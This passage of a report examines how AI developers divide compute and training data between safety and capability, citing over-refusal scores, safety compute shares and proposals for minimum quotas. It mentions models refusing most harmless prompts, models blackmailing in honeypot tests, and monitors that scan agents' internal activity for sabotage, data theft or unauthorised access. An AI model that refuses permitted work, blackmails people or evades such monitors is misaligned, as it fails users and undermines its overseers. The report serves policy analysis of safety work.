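Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, Olmo's score on harmful prompts nearly tripled, while its score on harmless ones fell by seven points. Many people would accept that tradeoff. K2-V2 stopped almost every attack but failed on 94% of the harmless prompts, which few companies would tolerate in a general assistant. Because the developers also used different training methods, the scores don't show how much safety data each model had, but they do measure the behavior developers have to answer for when users complain.

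Deadlines are another constraint, although companies seldom document how they affect the data. Anthropic's response to the blackmail problem may be an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that it trained on imitations of its honeypot tests, and it began using broader methods with Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't attribute this order to a release schedule, but it would make sense if a narrow fix was ready before a general one.

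A company can also change its training schedule. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the models it intended to release next while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold to gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, which give researchers time to find failures before the expensive run starts. Most of the work during the pause concerned security, so the delay is not evidence of a larger budget for safety data.

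### Safety spending outside the training data

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* and a Chinese news report by IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

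IT之家 adds that the estimate is conservative because Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for its safety classifiers. The company also noted that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage understates the effort involved.

The two news reports differ on what another figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 gives it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out, while EconoTimes gives it as the share of all research compute that AI-driven work used. The 6% figure is the same in both.

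A laboratory's spending on safety research does not determine how much safety data goes into its training mixture. Suppose a team trains 50 experimental models to perfect a safety dataset of 3 million tokens. The experiments all count as safety research, and they use 50 times as much compute as training one model of the same size on the final dataset once. The dataset may still be a tiny fraction of the production mixture. Another laboratory could fill a tenth of its mixture with old refusals and do no safety research.

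OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run a model, not to update its weights), though this varies a lot between workloads. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and look for signs of data theft, sabotage or unauthorised access.

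Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored models. The monitoring requirement covers RL training and evaluations with tools for OpenAI's more capable models, and all use of Astra with tools. If a third of a company's inference compute fell under such a rule, monitoring would add less than 7% to the total.

Anthropic also monitors its own agents. IT之家 reports that the company's real-time system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions in August 2026. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read roughly the 50 most urgent. This monitoring can also be the first step in setting a data mixture, because a blocked action is a failure that developers can investigate and train against.

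Spending on monitors and filters can partly replace spending on safety data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's safety on its own as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and considerably higher with an external risk control system. A company that runs the model on its own servers can rely on such a system. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it, and the paper notes that further fine-tuning could also weaken the model's built-in protections. Developers of open models therefore have more reason to invest in safety data, particularly data whose effects survive later training.

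### Proposals for a minimum share

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists the main precedents for reserving a fixed share of a laboratory's resources for safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum compute shares for transparent safety research and for serving customers.

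Gan, an economist, asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. His model starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Taking compute from customers worsens their service but leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but delays the benefits of better models. In the model, halving the share for capability research slows progress by about 29%, because progress depends on the square root of the compute.

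Whether safety research should take compute from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the compute once capability research is finished. In Gan's baseline, customers are the better source if they would then receive more than 63.5% of all compute. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too. Gan also finds that safety research should get more of its compute early, since knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. In the main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the result is useful for comparing policies but not as a forecast.

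Any minimum share requires a way to check it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work, sort it into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures, and the company would describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classed as having little effect on capability. In an example disclosure, projects in that category use 4% of all compute, capability research 64% and misuse classifiers another 4%.

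The percentages in this debate have different denominators:

| Figure | What it covers | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: about 6% | Safety work, excluding work that also improves capability | Research and development compute in one week |
| OpenAI: roughly 20% | Monitoring | The inference compute being monitored |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge: 20% | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by that date |
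| Bengio and colleagues: at least a third | Safety and ethical use | Research and development budgets |
| Gan: 5% | Safety research, as a starting assumption | All compute |
| Dean and Larsen: 4% | Research with little effect on capability, as an example | All compute |

The figures compare differently when they are all expressed as shares of research compute. Gan's 5% of all compute is about 9% of research compute, since customers use 45% of the total. The 4% in Dean and Larsen's example is about 6% of research compute, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

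Neither Gan's model nor Dean and Larsen's proposal sets a mixture of training data. Gan treats safety research as producing knowledge and doesn't specify what a model trains on. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. By that definition, OpenAI's training on beneficial traits would probably count as capability compute, because the model also became better at programming. Safety demonstrations inside an ordinary training run would probably count as capability compute too, along with the rest of the run.

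A regulator could instead try to set a minimum for safety data, and the logs that Dean and Larsen propose would help because they would record the datasets used in each research job. But a laboratory could easily meet a minimum share of examples with thousands of short, nearly identical refusals. These would use few tokens, but they would teach the model little about new situations and make it turn down more harmless requests.
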